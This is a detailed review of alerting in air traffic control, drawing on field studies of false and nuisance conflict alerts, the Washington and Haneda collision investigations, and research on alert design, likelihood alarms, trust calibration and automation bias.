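Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect among working controllers, in which false alerts lead them to ignore true ones. They examined aircraft tracks around 495 conflict alerts at five US en route centres and judged 45 percent of the alerts false, with a range of 28 to 58 percent across centres. If the effect were present, controllers at the centres with the most false alerts should have missed more true alerts or responded to them later.

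Wickens and colleagues found no sign of either. Centres with more false alerts did have more alerts without a response, but we would expect this if controllers were just ignoring the false ones. Suppose controllers everywhere respond to 90 percent of true alerts and 20 percent of false ones. About 30 percent of alerts would then get no response at a centre where 28 percent are false, and about 51 percent at a centre where 58 percent are false, even though controllers at both centres behave the same way.

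Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came on, so they had evidently seen the problem themselves. They relied more on the alert when a conflict's geometry was hard to picture. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert's algorithms needed no substantial change, though help with these harder cases might be worthwhile.

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), the conference version of the study, gives slightly different counts but adds that losses of separation were no more common where false alerts were more frequent. It also explains that a response meant a visible change in an aircraft's trajectory, so a controller who warned a crew about traffic without turning the aircraft would not appear to have responded.

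The result is reassuring but not conclusive. Five centres are very few for a comparison, and they differ in traffic, airspace and staffing. A busy centre might have both more false alerts and more experienced controllers, which could hide a real effect. Only about 270 of the alerts were true, or about 54 per centre, so the study could have detected a large drop in responses but probably not a small one.

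### How many alerts are a nuisance?

In an FAA study, Allendoerfer and colleagues judged the same kind of alert much less favourably. The agency's managers had requested the study after a midair collision and a near miss with an antenna in 2006, in which controllers seemed not to have seen, heard or properly responded to an alert. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, had recently listed eleven accidents with similar problems.

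Allendoerfer and colleagues matched alert records with recordings of radio calls from 5 en route centres and 17 terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. They had usable recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 minimum safe altitude warnings, which controllers receive when an aircraft is too close to the ground or an obstacle. They looked for any call that dealt with the situation, such as an instruction to turn or a warning about nearby traffic.

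| Type of alert | No response | Too short for a response to matter | No response, or response before the alert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| En route conflict | 62% | 31% | 87% |
| En route minimum altitude | 91% | 7% | 97% |
| Terminal conflict | 44% | 36% | 81% |
| Terminal minimum altitude | 61% | 53% | 87% |

The last column is the estimate that people usually quote as the nuisance rate. Allendoerfer and colleagues present it as a combination of all their evidence, but it can be calculated from two figures. Controllers did not respond to 62 percent of en route conflict alerts. In the other 38 percent they did respond, but about 67 percent of those responses came before the alert. Adding 67 percent of 38 to 62 gives 87 percent. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, a 2008 conference paper by Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, describes only the first column's shares as unnecessary,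 so there are two different published rates for the same alerts.

The middle column comes from a separate rule about duration. A radio exchange about a manoeuvre takes about 11 seconds on average, and an aircraft that is set up for landing needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. An alert that lasts less than 20 seconds therefore ends too soon for a response to it to be the cause. Either the controller had already acted or the aircraft were never going to come too close.

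The results of this rule depend heavily on how often the radar updates. En route positions update every 12 seconds, so the researchers counted only alerts that lasted for a single update. Terminal positions update about every 5 seconds, so there they counted alerts that lasted up to three updates, or 15 seconds. Another 34 percent of en route conflict alerts lasted between 13 and 36 seconds. Some of these must also have been shorter than 20 seconds, but the data are too coarse to show how many. Counting all of them would raise the en route rate from 31 to 65 percent.

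The results of the two rules differ most for en route altitude warnings, of which 91 percent received no response but only 7 percent were very short. Of the aircraft involved, 85 percent were on military, training or other flights with special arrangements. Such a flight can stay close to the ground for a long time by agreement, and the warning stays on throughout. A duration rule classifies this warning as useful, although the controller has no reason to act.

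An alert that gets no response isn't necessarily useless, because the controller may not have noticed it. Allendoerfer and colleagues point out that none of the 1,573 conflict alerts in their wider sample led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close. But that result is still compatible with a true rate of about one error per 500 alerts, which would matter a great deal in a system that produces alerts all day.

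An alert can also be useful when the controller has already acted. Controllers who warned crews about traffic before an alert typically did so about a minute and a half earlier, which leaves time for the plan to fail. The crew may have misheard the warning or looked at the wrong aircraft, and the alert may be the controller's first sign of the problem.

Allendoerfer and colleagues inferred from research in other fields that nuisance alerts make controllers respond worse to real ones, but didn't measure this themselves. They also cite a finding that people do better without an automated aid if its reliability is below about 70 percent, and they compare that threshold with the share of useful alerts. But reliability in that research means overall accuracy, which can exceed 99 percent for a conflict alert system even if most of its alerts are false, because conflicts are so rare. The comparison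 therefore doesn't show that controllers would be better off without the system.

The study reports that alerts can annoy people enough that they interfere with the equipment. During an accident investigation in the 1990s, the NTSB found that someone at an FAA facility had used paper and masking tape to mute the loudspeaker for altitude warnings.

The 45 percent from Wickens and colleagues and the FAA's 87 percent can both be correct because they measure different things. Wickens and colleagues asked whether an alert was true or false, while Allendoerfer and colleagues asked whether the controller learned anything from it, so they could count a true alert as a nuisance.

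Some systems perform far worse than either figure. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts from a West African system for high-altitude traffic, about one a day for eleven months. Experts judged 313 of them false. The paper also describes how a cry-wolf effect might spread between alarms that share the same sound, so that controllers who stop listening to conflict alerts might also ignore altitude warnings.

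### Why the laboratory and the field differ

The studies disagree less than their abstracts suggest. The student pilots showed only a slight, inconsistent delay, and the controllers showed no detectable delay. Still, there are good reasons to expect false alerts to affect controllers less than they affect people in experiments.

People who have to take an alert on trust have more reason to care how often it has been wrong. En route controllers can usually judge within seconds whether an alert is right, because they spend the whole shift watching the same traffic on radar and looking for conflicts, with the alert as a backup. The student pilots could also see the traffic, but it was in a corner of the screen and they had been told to give slightly more weight to tracking.

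The experiments also had far more conflicts than real airspace. About half the aircraft were on course to come too close, so a pilot saw dozens of true and false alerts in a session of less than an hour and could quickly learn how good the system was. Few controllers see enough true alerts to learn this. If controllers become slower to respond to true alerts, researchers will also find the change harder to detect, because they have so few cases to measure.

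False alerts could still be harmful in other settings, such as control towers. En route controllers look at radar nearly all the time, and their alerts are silent. Tower controllers also look out of the window and talk to aircraft on the ground, and their alerts are audible. They may need an alert more than en route controllers do and have less time to check it.

### The Washington collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) contains the most detailed public record of how a controller responded to a conflict alert before a fatal accident.

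One tower controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although the airport could have staffed the two positions separately. To make room for departures, he had asked the jet to circle to a shorter runway, which took it across the helicopter's route. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes a pilot responsible for staying clear of another aircraft by eye. The controller approved. It was dark, and the jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airplanes approaching from the south.

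The rest happened very quickly:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---:|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert comes on in the tower |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight |
| About 20 | The jet's crew receive a traffic advisory from their collision-avoidance system |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a crew member's microphone blocks most of the instruction |
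| 15 | The instructor says he has an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation |
| 1 | The jet's crew see the helicopter |

Alerts were routine in this tower. During the half hour before the collision, an alert was audible behind 18 of the controller's radio calls. One alert can continue through several calls, so this isn't a count of separate alerts. Investigators found five separate activations on the radar replay of the last 18 minutes. Controllers told them that alerts often came on for aircraft whose paths were already diverging, or continued after somebody had dealt with the problem.

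Close encounters were also routine. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. None of these roughly 15,000 encounters ended in a collision. Even if an alert had detected every one without error, a controller would have seen thousands of them end safely and had reason to expect the same of the next.

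The controller didn't ignore the alert, so "cry wolf" doesn't describe this case well. He spoke to the helicopter 6 seconds after the alert began, having spent part of that time finishing an exchange with another helicopter. He later told investigators that he had noticed the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it should have been. The problem was that he didn't issue the safety alert FAA rules called for, which would have given both crews the other aircraft's position and told them to turn, climb or descend immediately. He asked the helicopter crew a question instead, and his next call did not say where the jet was. He never warned the jet's crew about the helicopter.

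The NTSB attributes this partly to workload. Asking a question takes less thought than issuing a full safety alert, for which the controller has to work out a position, a distance and a manoeuvre. Another factor was that visual separation had worked so many times that the controller expected it to work again, according to Wilson's (2026) presentation to the Board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The alert conflicted with both his own plan and the pilot's assurance that the jet was in sight.

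This alert was the controller's best indication that the earlier plan was failing. But if the helicopter had passed safely behind the jet, the method Allendoerfer and colleagues used would have classed the alert as redundant, because the controller had dealt with the same conflict a minute and a half earlier.

He also had little time. By the averages in the FAA study, a radio exchange followed by the start of a climb takes 21 to 23 seconds, and only 20 seconds remained when he first spoke. But a small change of path can be enough to avoid a collision, and the NTSB concluded that either crew could have acted to avoid this one if the controller had issued a standard safety alert.

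The NTSB also criticised the alert for not showing how serious a conflict is. Its three algorithms look for aircraft converging in a straight line, aircraft manoeuvring towards each other and aircraft that are already close, but all three produce the same sound and the same flashing "CA" beside each aircraft. The controller has to work out the severity when there is least time to do so. The NTSB concluded that clearer signs of severity would reduce this mental work and probably speed up responses to the most critical alerts. It recommended that the FAA redesign the alert to reflect severity and then train controllers to use it.

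Wilson calls desensitisation, the gradual loss of response to frequent alerts, "a concern" at the airport. The NTSB cites the FAA study's nuisance rates in support, but its account of the controller's actions doesn't show that he had become desensitised. The tower supervisor couldn't remember the alert coming on, but the NTSB attributes his reduced alertness to complacency and to having worked for more than four hours.

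Graded alerts are a reasonable idea, but little experimental evidence supports them. The three-level alert that Wickens and Colcombe tested gave no general benefit. A faster response would have gained this controller only a few seconds. A graded alert would have helped him more if it had led him to give an instruction instead of asking a question, but nobody has tested whether graded alerts have that effect.

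The jet's own collision-avoidance system, TCAS, was of little help because it does not issue resolution advisories to a descending aircraft below 900 feet above the ground. The jet was at about 450 feet when its crew heard "Traffic, traffic". Their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they were busy turning onto the final approach. The designers of TCAS had chosen the limit to avoid nuisance advisories near airports, where aircraft often pass close to each other on purpose, but it also meant that the system could give no instruction in a real emergency at that height.

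ACAS Xa, the newer system, has the same limit. In the NTSB's simulations of the accident, it would have given the traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier but still no resolution advisory. When investigators changed the software to allow resolution advisories down to 300 feet, the risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90 percent. This result comes from one encounter, in which the danger was real, so it doesn't show how many extra advisories the change would cause on ordinary approaches. Crews within 10 nautical miles of this airport were already receiving about 15 resolution advisories a month. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether it could safely lower the limits in ACAS Xa, and to require the change on airliners only if it could.

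## How should a predicted risk be shown or sounded?

The conflict alert in the Washington tower made the same sound for every conflict, however close the aircraft were. By contrast, regulators require airliner manufacturers to separate cockpit alerts by urgency.

### Levels of urgency

The American rule for airliners, 14 CFR 25.1322, defines three alert levels by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must act on it.

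| Level | Crew must know | Crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Without the same hurry | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. Manufacturers must also rank the alerts within each level, for example by giving a terrain warning precedence over a collision-avoidance warning. Equipment names don't always match the rule's alert levels. Under the rule, a TCAS "traffic advisory" is a caution and a "resolution advisory" is a warning.

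These levels depend on time, but a predictive tool usually calculates a probability, and a likely event can be less urgent than an unlikely one. A near-certain shortage of runway capacity in three hours needs no more than an advisory, while a 5 percent chance of a collision in 20 seconds may justify a warning.

Controllers' alerts developed without a common classification scheme, so researchers for the FAA (2017) had to create one when they catalogued the alarms and alerts in NextGen, the agency's modernisation programme. They sorted alerts by urgency, the time available to respond and the consequences of not responding.

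In their handbook, Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin propose four alert levels. The highest is for immediate danger, such as an occupied runway, and the second is for a predicted conflict that will soon need action. The lower two are for information that may need a response and for equipment failures. They suggest giving each level its own shape as well as its own colour, such as a red square or a yellow triangle, because colours on some screens look washed out from the side and bright daylight makes tower displays hard to read.

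The conflict alert in American en route centres is visual only. It would not qualify as a warning or even a caution in a cockpit, where both must reach at least two senses.

### The warning nobody noticed at Haneda

On January 2, 2024, a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 landing at Tokyo's Haneda airport struck a Japan Coast Guard Dash 8 that had stopped on the runway. Five of the six people on the Coast Guard aircraft died, while all 379 people on the airliner escaped before fire destroyed it. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024), a warning about the occupied runway had been on the tower's screens for more than a minute.

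The tower controller told the Coast Guard crew that they were "number one" and should taxi to holding point C5, just short of the runway. They read this back correctly but understood it as permission to enter the runway. The aircraft crossed the holding point at 17:46:13. Seven seconds later, the runway monitoring system turned the runway yellow on the airport surface display and changed the colour of both aircraft's labels. The aircraft collided about 67 seconds after this alert, which would have been ample time for the controller to radio the airliner and for its crew to go around.

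The warning could appear at 14 places in the tower, but it made no sound. The runway controller did not notice whether it was on, and two colleagues did not recall seeing it. The controller was handling five aircraft and checking their positions by eye. During the same period, approach control asked to send arrivals closer together, and the controller refused.

The missing sound is only part of the explanation, because all three controllers had stopped expecting anything useful from the system. It was meant to warn them when an arriving aircraft was within 48 seconds of the runway and something else had passed a holding point. Its designers had built in margins for errors in the position data, which sometimes triggered warnings when the runway was clear, and warnings also appeared during normal, safe operations. The tower had no rules on how to respond to a warning, no formal training and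 no material explaining how the system worked. The controllers might have dismissed an audible warning too. In Washington the alert was audible, but the tower supervisor couldn't remember it.

A departure coordinator in the radar room did see on a screen that the Coast Guard aircraft seemed to be entering the runway, and wondered whether the airliner would go around. The coordinator then asked the tower what was happening with the airliner. Like the Washington controller's question to the helicopter crew, this left the listener to work out the danger.

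A similar system at Japan's New Chitose airport, where the defence ministry runs the tower, had instead used three sounds for different degrees of risk since 2013.

After the collision, the transport ministry (MLIT) assigned staff to watch the Haneda display full time. It ended this watch on October 31, 2024, when it added a sound to the warning, according to its progress list for safety measures, *羽田空港航空機衝突事故対策検討委員会 中間取りまとめで提言された対策の進捗状況一覧* (2024). The ministry also planned to begin using a separate display and sound for imminent danger by March 2026, after adjustments at each airport. The system would then have two alert levels, much like a caution and a warning in a cockpit.

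*Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions* (2026), which Japan presented to the region's aviation authorities that September, reports that Japan has strengthened controllers' alerts at its eight major airports. The paper gives no figures on how controllers respond to them. Japan also plans to install more runway status lights, which warn pilots directly and work independently of the controller's instructions, so they could help even when the controller has missed the problem.

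### Putting the alert where the controller is looking

Another way to reach a controller who is looking outside is to place the alert over the outside view. Bagassi and Corsi, in *Extended Reality Safety Nets for Attention Guidance in Airport Control Towers*, describe a trial in a simulator of the tower at Bologna, Italy. In each of five pairs of experienced controllers, one handled the runway and the other handled taxiing aircraft. Their headsets showed a label beside each aircraft they saw through the simulated window. If a vehicle entered the runway without permission while an aircraft was on it or about to land, the labels of the aircraft involved turned red. An alarm also sounded from the direction of the problem, because the headset covers only part of the wearer's view.

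Each pair first worked for about 30 minutes with ordinary equipment and then for about 30 minutes with the headsets. These are the averages for the five runway controllers:

| | Ordinary equipment | Headset |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time to react to the runway incursion | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Share of time looking down at screens | 52% | 26% |
| Switches between looking up and down | 338 | 239 |
| Physical workload (seven-point scale) | 1.8 | 3.3 |

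An aircraft on approach at 140 knots travels about 360 metres in the five seconds saved. The time fell from 14 seconds to 9, a saving of 36 percent, although Bagassi and Corsi write "almost 65%", apparently because 9 is about 64 percent of 14. The controllers thought the alerts improved their situational awareness, but their average rating for it hardly changed (8.7 without the headset and 8.6 with it). They attributed the extra physical effort to the headset.

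The trial can't show that placing the alert over the window caused the faster reactions. The ordinary equipment had no runway alert, so a loudspeaker and a flashing screen might have saved just as much time. The headset run also always came second, after the controllers had practised and seen a runway incursion in the first run. Bagassi and Corsi call for a comparison with the alerts that some airports already have. All the runs had good visibility, so the trial didn't test how the labels would work in fog, when controllers can't see the aircraft.

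### Telling sounds apart

Adding a sound helps only if the controller knows what it means. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe an American approach facility where two alarms have the same sound. One warns of wind shear and microbursts (violent downdraughts that can force an aircraft into the ground). The other is about runway light settings and goes off often, so controllers there may ignore the sound when it signals a microburst.

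In *Alarms, alerts, and warnings in air traffic control*, Ruskin, Corvin and colleagues (2021) searched the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential American scheme for reporting safety problems, to find out which alerts cause trouble. They found 370 reports filed by controllers between 2015 and 2020 that mentioned an alarm, alert or warning. Conflict alerts appeared in 195, minimum safe altitude warnings in 139, and systems that monitor runways for conflicts in around 30. The team classified the events as correct alerts, misses, false alarms or correct silences, and also interviewed former controllers.

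Reporting is voluntary, so these counts can't show how often an alert fails. A controller has more reason to report an alert that came late or caused confusion than one that worked, and almost no reason to report that no alert sounded when none was needed. The reports are more useful for finding out how things go wrong. For example, Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin conclude from the reports and interviews that some misses happened because somebody had silenced or suspended an alarm. On the radar displays used in American towers and approach facilities, a controller can silence the alarm for a predicted conflict, but the visual marking remains. Once the aircraft lose separation, the controller can no longer suppress the alert.

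The same two researchers then developed a structured interview for designing alerts, based on 15 properties such as volume, location and timing. In their first validation study, four controllers with an average of 21 years' experience used it to assess the existing conflict alert. They rated the importance of each property from 1 to 5 and chose the three most important. Three of the four controllers chose reliability, and two chose distinguishability.

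All four said that the conflict alert sounds similar to other alerts. Their suggestions included a lower pitch for the altitude warning and a conflict alert that becomes more noticeable as the danger grows. They wanted to see how much time and distance remained, but thought a countdown bar would be too distracting and preferred to adapt a wedge-shaped graphic already on their displays. However, one controller described the present tone as triggering a "built-in reflex", and everyone would need retraining to recognise a new one.

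This study tested the interview method, and none of the four controllers heard a redesigned alarm. *Creation of a novel microburst alarm for Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a later redesign. Two controllers explained what worked in the current microburst alarm and what should change, then chose the properties that mattered most for a new one. According to the handbook, the small group of union experts made choices that matched those of a large sample of controllers at a national meeting. This suggests that a few experts can represent their colleagues' preferences. Researchers would still have to play the new alarm among other alarms while controllers worked traffic to learn whether they recognise it sooner or confuse it less often.

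Response times are more direct evidence. *The impact of alerting design on air traffic controllers' response* (Kearney, Li and Lin, 2016) compared how 77 qualified controllers in the operations rooms at Dublin and Shannon responded to different alert designs during three kinds of critical event. In a 2019 follow-up in *Ergonomics*, Kearney, Li and two colleagues found that controllers responded significantly faster to a conflict when the alert named the problem in words than when it used the system's existing tones.

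Controllers spend their shifts listening to pilots, so a spoken alert may cover part of a read-back. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin therefore suggest reserving speech for the most urgent alarms and testing whether it helps or distracts. They also cite research in which delaying the less important, less reliable alarms slightly improved people's performance, presumably because some problems had disappeared before the alarm was due.

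### One alarm or several levels of likelihood

Most alerts are either on or off, so a controller gets the same alert whether the tool's estimate is just above the threshold or close to certainty. A likelihood alarm uses two or more kinds of alert for different ranges of probability. In the hypothetical trial of 1,000 approaches, the go-around predictor gave 40 alerts, of which 8 were correct. Suppose that its designers split them into two levels:

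| Alert | Number | Followed by a go-around | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Go-around likely" | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| "Go-around possible" | 30 | 2 | 7% |
| Single alert | 40 | 8 | 20% |

Suppose acting on a correct alert gains 3 units and acting on a false one loses 1. The controller should then act when the probability that an alert is correct is above 25 percent. Acting on every single-level alert gains 24 units and loses 32, so the controller would do better to ignore the tool. With two levels, acting only on the "likely" alerts gains 18 units and loses 4. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, but the two-level display gives the controller more of the information in them.

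Now suppose the benefit is 19 units, which lowers the threshold to 5 percent. The controller should then act on both levels, for a net gain of 120 units, the same as with the single alert. The extra level can do harm here, because a controller who treats "possible" as optional gains only 110 units. Grading is therefore useful when different levels call for different responses, but a single alert is simpler if the right response is always the same.

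In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms that indicate how likely a signal is. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring four numbers and deciding whether these came from a "signal" or a "no signal" condition. An automated monitor indicated the likelihood of a signal by colour or synthetic speech. The monitor could improve performance on both tasks. The likelihood information helped people divide their attention and informed their decisions, without necessarily adding to the demands on them.

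Wiczorek and Manzey compared likelihood alarms with single-level ones in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014). People trusted the likelihood alarms more, complied with them more often and did better both at responding to alerts and at a second task. The researchers also varied whether participants could check an alert against the underlying data. Checking improved decisions about alerts with both systems, but the time spent checking hurt performance on the second task only with the single-level alarm. This is probably because people using the likelihood alarm checked the doubtful alerts and spent less time on the strong ones.

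Neither experiment involved real air traffic, and the three-level alert that Wickens and Colcombe gave their student pilots had no general benefit. The case for grading alerts is reasonable when the operator has time to use the extra information. A controller with a minute to decide about a departure can check a doubtful prediction, but a crew with 20 seconds until a collision doesn't have time to.

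Displays also need to show likelihood and severity separately. If designers combine them into a single scale, a probable but harmless event and an improbable but deadly one could both be rated medium, although they call for different responses. The NTSB wants the conflict alert to show how serious a conflict is, which depends on how close the aircraft will come and how soon.

### Stating the problem or commanding an action

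A status display describes the problem, while a command display gives the operator an action to take. Sarter and Schroeder compared the two for aircraft icing in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall (lose lift). The two stalls need nearly opposite responses, so confusing them can make the situation much worse. For a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. For a tailplane stall, the pilot usually has to pull back and retract the flaps.

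Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended control actions. The researchers also varied whether the aid was right, whether the type of icing was familiar, when the icing began and whether the autopilot was on.

Accurate information from either a status or a command display helped pilots handle icing. When the information was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable to command displays unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

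One reason may be that a pilot who reads on a status display that the tailplane has ice can compare this with how the aircraft is handling before choosing a response. A command skips that comparison, which saves time when the command is right but removes a chance to catch a wrong one. Wrong information from the status display also hurt performance, however. With only nine pilots in each group, the size of the difference between the displays is uncertain.

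TCAS uses commands because a crew has only a few seconds to respond, and because two aircraft that both carry the system coordinate their advisories so that one climbs while the other descends. If each crew saw only a description of the conflict, both might decide to climb. These reasons are much weaker for a prediction that gives a controller a minute or more to respond. Controllers also have information that the software may lack, such as what they have just agreed with a crew or a neighbouring controller.

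### Showing a 60 percent chance of a go-around

Suppose a tool makes a calibrated estimate that an arriving aircraft 4 nautical miles from the runway has a 60 percent chance of going around. At 140 knots, the aircraft is less than two minutes from landing. Another aircraft is waiting to take off from the same runway.

This is a caution under the cockpit definitions, because the controller should know about it now and will soon have to decide whether to release the departure, but nobody is in immediate danger. Amber therefore fits better than red. If no other aircraft could be affected, an advisory, such as a silent mark beside the flight on the display, would be enough.

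The experience at Haneda is a reason to add a sound when a departure is waiting. False alerts need not make the sound intolerable. At its threshold for 10 nautical miles, the JFK model would have alerted about three times a day, and even several times as many alerts would be far fewer than the conflict alerts in the Washington tower. The sound should be distinct and fairly quiet. A spoken alert would be risky because controllers could mistake the words "go around" for a pilot's report or for the existing "Go Around!" alarm, which signals immediate danger.

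The text should describe the prediction, such as "go-around likely", and leave the decision about the departure to the controller. An instruction to hold the departure would be unnecessary four times out of ten, and the software might have no record that the waiting crew has already asked for more time. The tool should also display any reason it can identify, such as an aircraft slow to leave the runway, because the controller can check that by looking out of the window.

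It is less clear whether the tool should print "60%". A number gives more information than a word, but the difference between 60 and 63 percent will rarely change what a controller does. At this speed the JFK model would update the number about every 13 seconds, and the constant changes would draw attention needlessly. Two or three levels would be steadier, with boundaries at the probabilities where the best response changes. If a wasted departure slot does as much harm as a timely alert does good, the cost rule puts one boundary at 50 percent. The tool could switch to "likely" at 50 percent and switch back only below 40, so that small changes in the estimate don't make the alert flicker.

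If the crew does begin to climb, the controller no longer needs a prediction. If the departing aircraft is already rolling by then, the two may be about to converge just beyond the runway, so the tool should replace the amber mark with a red warning and a more urgent sound.

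## How can trust be matched to a tool's reliability?

Even when a prediction is displayed clearly, the controller has to decide how far to believe it. Controllers who trust a tool too much will follow its wrong predictions, and those who trust it too little will ignore correct ones. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a tool matches its reliability in the situation at hand.

### Trust as an attitude

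Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviews research on trust between people and applies it to machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, such as a colleague or a piece of software, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed.

Trust affects behaviour only indirectly. People's beliefs about a tool shape their trust in it, and that trust shapes what they intend to do. Their actions also depend on their workload, their confidence in their own judgement and the time they have. For example, a controller may trust a conflict probe but not use it because looking at the radar is quicker, or doubt an alert but follow it because they are too busy to check.

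Lee and See call all such behaviour "reliance". Research on alarms uses the word more narrowly, to mean acting as if nothing is wrong when there is no alert, and calls acting on an alert "compliance". The same person can comply too much and rely too little, or the reverse.

Trust can also be right on average but wrong in particular cases. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how closely trust follows changes in a tool's capability. If a go-around predictor does much worse in snow than in clear weather, but a controller trusts it equally in both, that trust has poor resolution. Lee and See use "specificity" to mean how far trust attaches to a particular part of a system. For example, a controller might trust conflict alerts for aircraft in level flight but not for aircraft turning onto parallel approaches.

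### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and measure compliance and reliance from people's behaviour, such as the response times Wickens and Colcombe used. To measure calibration, they also need to know how reliable the tool was in the same cases, because a trust score of four out of five might be right for one tool and far too high for another.

Even a trust score that matches the tool's average reliability can be misleading. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and two controllers each accept 80 of them. The first can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and accepts 64 right and 16 wrong. The second accepts 78 right and 2 wrong. Both might report the same level of trust, and both have an acceptance rate that matches the tool's reliability. But if rejecting a wrong recommendation also counts as a correct decision,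 the first controller makes 68 correct decisions and the second makes 96. The first would have done better to accept everything, which gives 80 correct decisions.

### When people follow a tool that is wrong

Automation bias means relying on a tool when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the tool did not report it. In a commission error, a person acts on the tool's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested for both errors in scenarios flown by pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials.

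Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other evidence more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis. Careful pilots may simply be more likely both to check and to describe themselves as accountable, so an airline could not assume that imposing accountability would make its pilots check more.

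Pilots also tended to "remember" evidence they would have expected to see but that was not there. Asking people afterwards whether they checked is therefore a poor way to measure checking.

To find out whether an aid causes people to miss events, researchers need a comparison group without the aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 students. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave wrong instructions for another 6.

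| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events among the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

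Students with the aid did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and losing about 6 on the other 12. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the results as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. If the students had behaved in the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation weights every event equally, which would be wrong in an aircraft, where one missed warning can matter more than many late button presses.

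On average, the students thought that the aid announced 81 percent of events and gave correct instructions 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent for both. Judged by these estimates, they trusted it too little, yet they followed it when the gauges in front of them showed that it was wrong. Someone who saw only their questionnaire answers might have tried to persuade them that the aid was more reliable than they thought, which could have made these errors more frequent.

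The aid apparently didn't save its users any effort. They found the work as difficult as the other group did, and they followed the target no better. So their errors don't seem to have come from giving more attention to something else.

The participants were students with ten minutes of practice and nothing at stake, and the aid failed far more often than cockpit equipment normally does. Professional training might weaken the bias, but rarer failures might strengthen it, because a pilot who has never seen a system fail has less reason to check it.

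Checking can also be harder in a real cockpit than it was for the students, who only had to look at a gauge. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) argues that many and perhaps most errors of judgement in modern cockpits are failures to notice that one indication doesn't fit the others. She cites the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. The pilots apparently wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, where "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The number looked right by itself, so to catch the error the crew had to compare it with the selected mode and with how fast the aircraft was descending.

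### Showing how confident the tool is

An operator who knows only a tool's overall reliability can't tell which of its recommendations to doubt. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested whether showing operators how the tool's confidence changed would help. They studied aircraft icing, where Sarter had earlier found that wrong advice left pilots worse off than no advice.

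Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid for handling icing. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also saw a continually updated indication of the aid's confidence level. Pilots who saw this indication had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response to the icing when it didn't work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

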